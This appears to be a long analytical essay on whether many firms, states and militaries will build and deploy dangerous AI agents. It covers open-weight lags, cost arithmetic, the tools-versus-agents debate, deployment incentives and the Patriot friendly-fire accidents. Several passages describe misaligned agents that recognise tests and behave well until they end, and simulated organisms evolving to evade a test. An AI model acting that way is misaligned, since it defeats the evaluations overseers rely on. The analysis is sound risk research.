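Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), a study led by Epoch AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Computing also gets cheaper as chips improve, though more slowly.

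One pair of models in a table by Epoch AI fits that estimate well. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher with less than a sixth of that computing, so the computing needed halved every eight months. But such comparisons can be very unreliable, as a second pair shows. In May 2025 DeepSeek released a model that matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with about an eighth of the computing. If progress over those three months explained the whole difference, the computing needed would have halved every month. Most of the difference must have come from something else, such as how efficiently the two companies worked or what one could learn from the other.

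Developers learn from each other in several ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several rivals had their own within months. Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and knowing that something works gives other developers a reason to try it.

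A developer can also copy a stronger model's behaviour by training on its answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and describes the evidence as patchy. The gains are hard to estimate partly because they vary greatly between benchmarks, and a distilled model may do well on the tests its makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. People also disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed little to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came third on a major index in July 2026, and that the company succeeded by carrying out known methods well. If so, stopping distillation would slow Moonshot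 AI less than American companies hope.

Stealing a model would be faster than any of these routes. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, so a thief who copies the file gets in a day what the owner spent months and perhaps a billion dollars to develop. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

### Open-weight models

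Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter these open-weight models without having to steal them. This increases the number of actors that could deploy an agent, because they don't have to build one from nothing. A firm or small state that downloads a capable model, retrains it and connects it to its own systems has made its own decision to deploy. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Publication is also permanent, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

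Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, describes an October 2026 test in which researchers gave Zhipu's GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Estimates differ on how long the rest of the world waits for such a model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being a little worse. If the open-weight model's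 estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

Other evidence suggests that four months is an underestimate. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, partly on problems that are not public, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had implied a gap of about two months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that some private tests run open-weight models through outside services that may worsen their performance. Epoch also cannot score models that the leading companies have not released.

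The lag also differs by skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was level overall with an OpenAI model six months older, but in hacking it matched an Anthropic model only four months older. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that the lag in cyber abilities had shrunk from six to ten months to four to seven. In October, Epoch put it at six to seven months. In early December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at 93 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, while Tom's Hardware thought the Chinese lag might grow to nine months.

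For an argument about decades, whether the figure is three months or nine matters less than whether companies will keep publishing their best models once those models are dangerous. Epoch AI describes how Meta championed open weights in 2024 and then backed away, while Baidu moved in the opposite direction after DeepSeek's success. Chinese companies led the field for most of 2026, and then Nvidia and Reflection released new models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. With so many publishers, one company's decision to stop changes little, and the unilateralist's curse applies to publication as directly as to deployment.

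Copies of an open-weight model share its flaws, so each new user does not add an independent chance of producing a dangerous agent. The number of independent actors grows only when users retrain the model or give it new powers, because those changes can introduce new flaws.

### What keeps actors out

The main barrier to training a frontier model is the cost of computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. The final training run accounts for only part of this spending, since developers use most of their computing for experiments. A newcomer that copies a published method can skip some of those experiments, but seldom all.

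Even with enough money, Chinese companies can't easily buy the best AI chips, because the United States restricts their export to China. Some companies have worked around the rules by smuggling chips or renting them in other Asian countries. Late in 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI allegedly had to delay new models as a result. The restrictions may have less effect over time, because DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, and Epoch thinks China becomes more likely to catch up in chip production the further ahead one looks.

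Electricity also limits who could build such an agent. Epoch expects the next data centres to hold millions of chips. Each chip needs a kilowatt or more, including cooling, so a million chips need at least a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few small states could spare that much, and a secret project using it would be hard to hide.

Skilled staff are scarce and tend to go where they get higher pay and more computing power. Epoch estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leading developers could also widen their lead by withholding their strongest models, which would prevent followers from training on those models' outputs, or by using them to speed up their own research.

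Most of these barriers apply to reaching the frontier, but an actor can be dangerous without reaching it. If an agent at some fixed level of ability is dangerous, the cost of building one falls over time.

### A worked example

If the final training run for the first such agent costs $1 billion and a smaller firm or state can spend $10 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100. For comparison, CAISI reports that Zhipu AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year, and the smaller actor could afford the run after about three and a half years.

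| Change to the assumptions | Years |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 |
| Algorithms halve the computing every 5 months | 2.4 |
| Algorithms halve the computing every 14 months | 5.3 |
| Export controls make computing five times as expensive for this actor | 4.7 |
| Nine tenths of the budget goes on experiments | 5.2 |

Each further tenfold increase in the cost of the first run delays the smaller actor by only about 21 months. If the first run cost $10 billion, the smaller actor could therefore follow a little over five years after the first success. Controls that make computing five times as expensive add about 14 months, which could be valuable in an emergency but is a small part of thirty years.

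By the same arithmetic, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing should be about 21 months behind, yet Chinese companies have trailed by seven months on average. At these rates, a seven-month lag corresponds to only a twofold disadvantage in computing. Copying, distillation and efficient work presumably explain the difference, along with benchmarks that overstate the followers' abilities. An actor that can copy may therefore need less time than the table shows, and one that can download the weights has to wait only as long as open-weight models lag behind the leading ones.

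The example could also be too pessimistic. Algorithms may not keep improving at the past rate, especially once the easy gains are gone. Epoch also notes that some innovations bring larger efficiency gains to those who train at larger scale, so they may help small actors less. Still, halving the assumed speed of both kinds of progress only raises the answer to seven years. Small actors would be kept out for decades only if progress slowed far more than that, or if somebody stopped them from getting chips and weights.

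### What "over decades" means

The argument counts decades from the date when actors can first build such agents, and forecasts of that date differ widely. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI surpasses people at essentially all intellectual work by about the end of 2027. The project's members have since revised their dates by a few years but still treat the matter as urgent.

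*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that also gave an even chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that estimated dates have moved earlier quickly since then.

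Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A dangerous agent needs only the skills that help it gain power, and could be excellent at hacking and research but poor at giving tax advice. Dangerous agents could therefore arrive earlier even if the late dates are right, though those dates do not imply that they will.

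If such agents can be built early, there are more years in which a failure could happen but fewer actors at the start. Suppose that the four leading American companies become able to build them on the same day, and the six Chinese companies seven months later. The first two years then contain about 16.5 actor-years. With a per-actor risk of 1% a year and independent failures, the chance of at least one failure in those two years is about 15%. The per-actor risk would have to be about 4% a year for that chance to reach one half. Anyone who expects a disaster in the first two years must therefore think that the leading companies themselves are quite likely to fail, and the number of actors in the world has little effect on that conclusion.

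Under the worked example's assumptions, firms and states with $10 million could build these agents three and a half years after the first company did, so even if the first agent arrives early, many actors could build one soon afterwards.

If the ability to build dangerous agents arrives later, the argument is weaker for the next thirty years but intact for the thirty years after that. If ten actors became able to build such agents in 2030, each with a 1% risk of failure a year, the chance of at least one failure by 2056 would be about 93%. If they became able to in 2050, it would be about 45%, because the risk would run for only six years. More actors might be ready by 2050, but developers would also have had two more decades to learn how to make agents safe.

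### Could the first to succeed stop the rest?

Later actors matter only if nobody stops them from building such an agent. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite agree with Shulman and Armstrong that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it used that advantage to stop others, the danger would depend almost entirely on whether its own agent was safe.

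Whether a lead of months is enough to disarm rivals depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If it made progress ten times as fast, a leader seven months ahead could do nearly six years' worth of work before its follower reached the leader's starting point. Without that speedup, seven months is little time to disarm anyone. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other writers who think that spies would soon erase any lead.

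A company would have a harder time than a country because its nearest rivals are closer to it in capability. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each released a model between February and April 2026, and the best from each company scored within about four points of one another on Epoch's index, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the individual scores. Unless one of them pulls ahead sharply, the first to build such an agent would have three competitors at almost the same stage, and could probably stop them only with its government's help.

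A government could also use its lead to slow its own companies down instead of trying to stop others. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. At the rate in Gan's scenario, spending all of a seven-month lead on safety research would cut the later hazard by about 45%. But a government will give up its lead only if it thinks the lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead first. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

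## Do companies gain by building and releasing autonomous agents?

A company that can build a dangerous agent still needs a reason to deploy one. The obvious reason is money, but researchers disagree about whether customers want agents or only the work that agents do. If customers only want the work, companies might use safer systems to do it, which would greatly weaken the premise that some actors will have strong reasons to deploy dangerous agents.

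### Services or agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people value AI systems for the services they perform, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability the others need. A company can build a bounded system for each service, combine several for larger jobs, and automate the development of new ones. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. He thinks it could do anything a single superintelligent agent could do, so the practical incentives for building such an agent "appear surprisingly weak".

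One of his examples is cancer research. Other writers had worried that an agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, from modelling cells to allocating money, and that developers would be unlikely to train one system to do them all. Separate systems could do the tasks while people approved the plans, as the law often already requires. He makes a similar point about business strategy. Companies will let machines act in financial trading because speed matters so much there, but a system that can make excellent long-term decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and an executive can choose one without falling behind.

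The essayist Gwern Branwen takes the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2018). A tool AI only gives information, as Google Maps suggests a route, and a person decides whether to act on it. Branwen argues that the person slows everything down. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, no improvement to the trading program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of checking. If AI cuts the other nine hours to six minutes, checking takes over 90% of the remaining time, and a rival that skips it finishes eleven times as fast.

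Having a human check an agent's decisions may also stop helping much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, players at first improved on their programs' choices. From around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, even misclicks, and now they mostly prepare opening moves.

Branwen also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard question, and when to look something up or run an experiment. It can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a good argument about performance, but companies care about profit after paying for accidents, so the better performer could still be the worse investment. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects that "the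 pressure will always be there".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent. Drexler argues against a system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. He counts stable agents with limited tasks among his services, and a program that spends a day fixing a company's software could be one of them. But that program plans over many steps with little human direction, so it is also an agent in the sense relevant to the five premises. Companies could therefore deploy millions of agents even if Drexler is right that nobody needs a machine with open-ended goals. In that case, each agent should be less dangerous than such a machine, because its small task and budget would limit the harm it could do.

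A company that divides the work among bounded systems may still end up with an agent, though. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, a second predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks. Together the systems pursue long-term profit, even if none of them does so by itself.

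So far, companies have moved towards more autonomy, as Branwen expected. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on a customer's behalf. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, says companies build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against the technology, but the companies would probably agree with them on this point.

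Drexler also expected broad ability to come from combining specialised parts, and thought a single general agent would need a conceptual breakthrough. Instead, companies train one general model and adapt it to translation, programming, medical questions and other tasks, so the step from a service to a general agent is smaller than he expected. His predictions about supervision were more accurate. Operator asked for confirmation before it placed an order, and Claude Code by default asks before it changes a file or runs a command. But users of Claude Code can switch these requests off, so the amount of supervision depends partly on how many requests they are willing to answer.

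Drexler didn't expect weak commercial incentives to keep such agents from being built. He thought so many people dreamed of building AGI that somebody would do it unless others actively prevented them, and that advanced AI services would make AGI easier to build. He also worried that people might build agents just to make as much money as possible.

### How much agency do buyers want?

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, takes a position between these. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that companies will want systems with goals of some kind, but doubts that they will want the dangerous kind. She describes a scale with a thermostat at one end and, at the other, a system that takes every opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, from upgrading the house to building a mining empire. "Weak pseudo-agents" fall in between. They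 reliably produce a result in familiar circumstances but don't search for new ways to produce it. An example would be a robot that tidied a house by following a huge number of if-then rules.

Grace argues that the more agentic a system is, the worse its side effects will be if its goal is slightly wrong, and that customers will suffer some of them. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. The most profitable amount of agency is therefore probably well short of the maximum. People also rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies have little reason to train agents with the very long-term goals that would make taking over the world worthwhile.

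She also points out that agents will compete with people who have good AI tools, not with people alone. An agent that makes pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the tools of late 2022. Agents keep an advantage in quick exchanges, where fetching a tool takes longer than doing the task. That delay doesn't matter in a large financial decision, where a person has time to get out a calculator. If an agent is only slightly better than a person with tools, customers may well choose the person, because they cannot verify the agent's goals.

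Companies might still end up selling agents that nobody particularly wanted. Carlsmith compares this to a market where customers buy flammable tables because the only cheap wood is flammable, though they would be just as happy with fireproof ones. The cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner that learns new tasks quickly. Even so, Carlsmith thinks the main reason to expect agents is that they are useful, and he would be substantially reassured if systems that aren't agents could do the same work. He also warns that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

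Grace's arguments give good reason to expect most products to be tamer than the system with the mining empire, but they are weaker against the claim that somebody will sell or use something more dangerous. In 2022 she sketched one possible future in which people mostly want systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything, and that future already looks unlikely. Customers' distrust of agents may not last either, because they will tend to trust an agent that has worked well for two years, whatever its goals are. But if she is right about most of the market, fewer actors will deploy dangerous systems, and the chance of at least one failure will be lower.

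### The decision to deploy

In Carlsmith's account, a company's decision to deploy an agent depends on what it believes about the agent and what it stands to gain or lose. The gains include profit, power, prestige, progress on problems such as disease, and keeping up with a rival. The losses include a failed product, lawsuits, regulation, a damaged reputation and, in the worst cases, harm to the decision-makers and their families. Even a misaligned agent can be profitable for a while, and the company may expect to contain any damage.

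Suppose a safe agent would earn a company 10, while a misaligned one would earn 4 and then cost the company 100. If the company puts the chance of misalignment at q, the expected value of deployment is

10(1 − q) + (4 − 100)q = 10 − 106q

The company gains by deploying if q is below about 9.4%.

An obviously misaligned agent fails this test because its q is close to 1. Few people would buy it anyway, as with the robot that kills the cat. Carlsmith expects even reckless developers to test their systems extensively. He suggests that something like misalignment had already limited the usefulness of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model seemed to contain a lot of medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting at it because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text, not to help them. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to correct any misbehaviour they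 can see.

An agent that behaves well in tests and badly later is more worrying. Suppose the company starts with a q of 10%. If misaligned agents fail its tests nine times out of ten, a pass lowers q to about 1.1%, and deployment looks clearly worthwhile. But if a misaligned agent can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, it will pass as often as a safe one. A pass then gives no evidence of safety, so q stays at 10%, slightly too high to justify deployment. A company that wrongly trusts its tests will release an agent about nine times as risky as it believes.

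This can happen even in very simple systems. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. His program tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria randomised the inputs to make the tests harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some still passed. Nobody designed the organisms to deceive him. The deception evolved because the program deleted mutants that copied themselves too fast during the test.

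An agent might also pass its tests without deceiving anyone, then fail later when it meets a new situation or its users give it new tools. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines in return for food and entertainment, and their cooperation is sincere. But governments and companies would find it hard not to use them during a pandemic, and as people relied on the chimpanzees for more work, the chimpanzees would find chances to take what they wanted. The example shows why a useful agent would be tempting to deploy. It is weaker evidence about how an AI agent would behave, because Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees don't care about helping people, whereas developers may be able to train agents that do.

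A company also has less reason to test when its tests are poor. If q is 5%, deploying immediately has an expected value of 4.7. Suppose the delay from further testing reduces the expected value by 3. If the testing catches every misaligned agent, the expected value still rises to 6.5. If it catches only half of them, the expected value falls to 4.1, and the company does better to deploy immediately.

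### When other people bear the loss

These calculations assume that the company pays for its own mistakes. Economists call a cost that falls on somebody else an externality, and externalities can make deployment profitable when it is bad for society. Suppose an agent earns a company 10 and creates an expected loss of 100, of which the company bears 1%. The company comes out ahead by 9 and deploys the agent. It would hold back only if it bore more than 10% of the loss. Society as a whole loses 90, not counting benefits to customers, and would gain only if those benefits exceeded 90.

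Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, except that emitters hardly notice the effect of their own emissions, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it. That should make them more careful, but perhaps not careful enough. Suppose releasing an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. An executive's own risk is then roughly that of dying on American roads in a year, which most people accept without much thought. For eight billion people, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. If companies released 900 such agents over thirty years and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would be about 9%. Executives who think a rival will soon release a similar agent may consider themselves even less responsible for the danger. Carlsmith adds that people have often risked their lives for power, glory or scientific discovery.

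Liability makes companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which may help explain why competition hasn't ruined safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. According to Carlsmith, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The two crashes killed 346 people, so the direct costs alone were nearly $60 million per death, while American regulators typically value a life at about $10 million. If AI companies could expect similar costs, assuming that they bear only 1% of the loss would be much too pessimistic.

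But Boeing sold the plane anyway. Huge costs deter a company only from risks it recognises, and a company whose agent has passed every test may see hardly any risk. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth 500 would gain 10 by deploying an agent and is fully liable for any harm the agent causes. If the agent is certain to cause a loss of 100, deploying it is unprofitable. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is still 100, but the company can expect to pay at most 5, so it deploys the agent.

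Liability therefore works better for common, limited harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than for rare and enormous ones. Requiring approval before release, as drug regulators do, doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay afterwards, but it can keep useful products off the market. Carlsmith suggests that self-driving cars may be too safe by the time they are widespread, because slightly less safe ones could have replaced human drivers earlier.

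### Could a non-agentic AI compete?

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would provide many of the benefits of advanced AI without being an agent. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people do rather than to imitate or please them. Because a prediction can affect its own outcome, as in an election, developers could ask what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing to make the system both safer and more accurate, because it should bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training objective. Their proposal is a research plan and doesn't show that such a system would sell.

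One proposed use of a Scientist AI is to help human scientists. It would compete with agents that can propose an experiment, run it, read the results and start the next one. Bengio and colleagues argue that good predictions are enough to design good experiments. If the hard part of the research is deciding what to try, a Scientist AI might do almost as well as an agent. It would also be at little disadvantage in medicine, where a trial can take years whoever designs it. But in software research, where an experiment may take minutes, waiting for a person to run each one would be a serious disadvantage.

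A customer could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI whom Branwen quotes, pointed out that a program can calculate the best action and then either display it or carry it out. He took this to mean that tools should be easy to build, but it also means that a tool can be made into an agent. Somebody could ask a Scientist AI which action would be most likely to raise profits, have another program carry it out, and repeat. The developers could block such questions, but they couldn't enforce this if they published the weights or a rival copied the method.

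It may have better prospects as a guardrail, another use that Bengio and colleagues propose, because it would not have to outperform agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is above a set limit. A company might pay for this to avoid accidents that would cost it money. But somebody has to set that limit. Suppose an action is worth 1 to a company and could cause a loss of 1,000. If the company bore the whole loss, it would block the action whenever the chance of harm was above 0.1%. If it bore only 1% of the loss, it would block the action only when the chance was above 10%. Even a perfectly accurate guardrail would then allow far too much risk, unless a regulator or an insurer set the limit.

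## Would militaries deploy agents they cannot fully control?

Lawsuits and falling sales restrain a military much less than they restrain a company, because a military has no customers and cannot go bankrupt. But it can lose battles, soldiers and sometimes the whole country. These stakes give it reasons both to deploy autonomous systems and to distrust them. A weapon that acts by itself may win a fight that humans would lose by reacting too slowly, but it may also fire on its own side.

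### What autonomy offers

Speed is the oldest reason for militaries to let weapons act without waiting for a human. The curve of the earth may hide a missile skimming the waves from a ship's radar until it is 30 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about half a minute, and in that time the crew must identify it, decide and fire. Navies have therefore had defensive weapons that can fire automatically since the 1980s. The Pentagon now expects similar pressure in attack. In April 2026 it approved a new, unpublished doctrine for choosing targets, which Bloomberg News reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine warns that faster wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

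Autonomy also helps when communications fail. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can recognise its target can still finish the attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target, carries a small Nvidia computer for this purpose. Jamming also stops the operator from calling the drone back, so autonomy is most useful when the operator cannot correct the drone's mistakes.

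Machines can also take risks in place of soldiers. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine and let Ukraine attack without endangering aircrews, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Remote-controlled drones protect aircrews too, so this is only partly an argument for autonomy. Autonomy could let one operator supervise many drones, which matters to an army short of people.

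The last reason is that a military may fear a rival is ahead, even if the rival is not. A government that cannot tell how advanced a foreign programme is may assume it is ahead and speed up its own, and the rival may then do the same.

### Why commanders might refuse

Commanders need to know what a weapon will do because they plan around it. An unreliable weapon can hit their own troops, start a fight they wanted to avoid or leave a gap in the line. Armies also depend on obedience, so they would not want an agent that reinterprets its orders.

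Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists who have worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, have written about both sides of this question. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz analyses autonomous weapons in terms of two features, faster operation and less human control. A military wants the speed but has reason to fear the loss of control, and it is unsure how much speed it would gain or how much control it would lose. In earlier work that Kempkey and colleagues cite, he argued that AI could favour states that move first and those that can adopt it on a large scale.

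In 2021, Scharre doubted that there was an AI arms race in the strict sense. AI is a general technology rather than a weapon that rivals can count, and Kempkey and colleagues report his finding that military spending on it was growing far more slowly than spending in real arms races. Spending has risen since. Scharre also warned that states that believe they are in a race may cut testing short and field unsafe systems, even if that belief is wrong.

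Militaries reluctant to use weapons they could not fully control have seldom refused them entirely. Ancient armies used war elephants for centuries, although a frightened elephant could turn and trample the soldiers behind it. The Roman historian Livy writes that Carthaginian drivers carried a chisel and a mallet to kill any elephant that ran wild. Commanders accepted the risk because they found elephants useful and thought they could stop them. A military might well take the same view of an AI agent, and the danger would then depend on whether it could actually stop the agent.

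### The Patriot accidents

Automated weapons can fail even when a rich and well-trained army operates them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery did not receive the signal that should have identified it as friendly. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they trusted the computer's classification.

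In early April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says that the officer in charge responded to a false missile track by ordering the launchers only to get ready. But the system was in automatic mode, so launchers that were ready fired. Between these two accidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar.

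The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine attacks by Iraqi ballistic missiles during the main fighting. The Patriots hit two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Even such rare mistakes mattered because there were so few enemy missiles to intercept. If every flight had come within range, a system that spared 99.99% of friendly aircraft would still have hit about four.

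The sociologist Charles Perrow had already explained why accidents like these are hard to prevent. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, describes systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and in which events follow one another too quickly for people to work out what is happening. Perrow calls accidents in such systems normal, even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

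The Tornado accident fits this description well. It resulted from a combination of an overly broad classification rule, a missing identification signal, a battery with poor links to its headquarters, and training that taught soldiers to trust the software. Any one of these might have been harmless alone.

Other sociologists have objected that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Sailors on aircraft carriers, for example, train constantly, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Perrow's theory also gives no accident rate, so it cannot be used to estimate p, the yearly per-actor risk. It does suggest that a military would struggle to reduce p to zero by testing. The US Army tightened its procedures after the accidents but kept the Patriot.

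### Weapons and general agents

The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people, and the harm went no further. In its automatic mode, the Patriot was an autonomous weapon, but it could never have been a dangerous agent because it lacked nearly all the skills that bring power. It could not copy itself to another computer, persuade an officer to leave it switched on, or plan its next move.

Most of the evidence about militaries concerns systems like the Patriot, while most of the argument about catastrophe depends on general agents smarter than humans. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition sets no level of intelligence, so a simple mine-like device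 and a superhuman agent with control of a missile could both qualify.

Time pressure and misplaced trust in software would also affect people who use general agents. But commanders' wish for obedience may be less of a safeguard with these agents, because a misaligned one might obey perfectly until its tests were over, whereas a faulty Patriot made mistakes that everyone could see. A commander who insisted on obedience would then choose the misaligned agent over a safer one that sometimes refused.

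Militaries would also have many non-weapon uses for general agents, such as breaking into computer networks, reading intelligence reports and planning supplies. These jobs need the skills that make a misaligned agent dangerous, yet the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, excludes cyber capabilities. According to NDTV, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in June 2026 that the department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information, and that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Even if such agents never fired a weapon, officers could come to depend on them for most of what they know about a battle.

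### Policy and practice at the end of 2026

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary by weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The new targeting doctrine is consistent with that statement, since it describes a possible future in which AI would start actions while people monitored them, whereas now people start the actions. The doctrine also tells commanders not to rely too much on AI without human oversight.

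Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in his AI strategy of January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, so he may not have been thinking of misaligned agents in particular. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced commercial models widely available "without delay". The memorandum is the clearest official evidence that the American military wants general systems as well as better drones.

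The same memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders research to achieve this. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. These requirements are sensible, but researchers do not yet know how to guarantee either one for an agent smarter than its operators, and deadlines for buying models do not solve that problem. The White House also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by early September) and a classified annex.

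On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone projects together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo under which the command would begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come. The command's approved mission emphasizes cheap, mass-produced uncrewed systems, so its creation is mostly evidence about narrow weapons.

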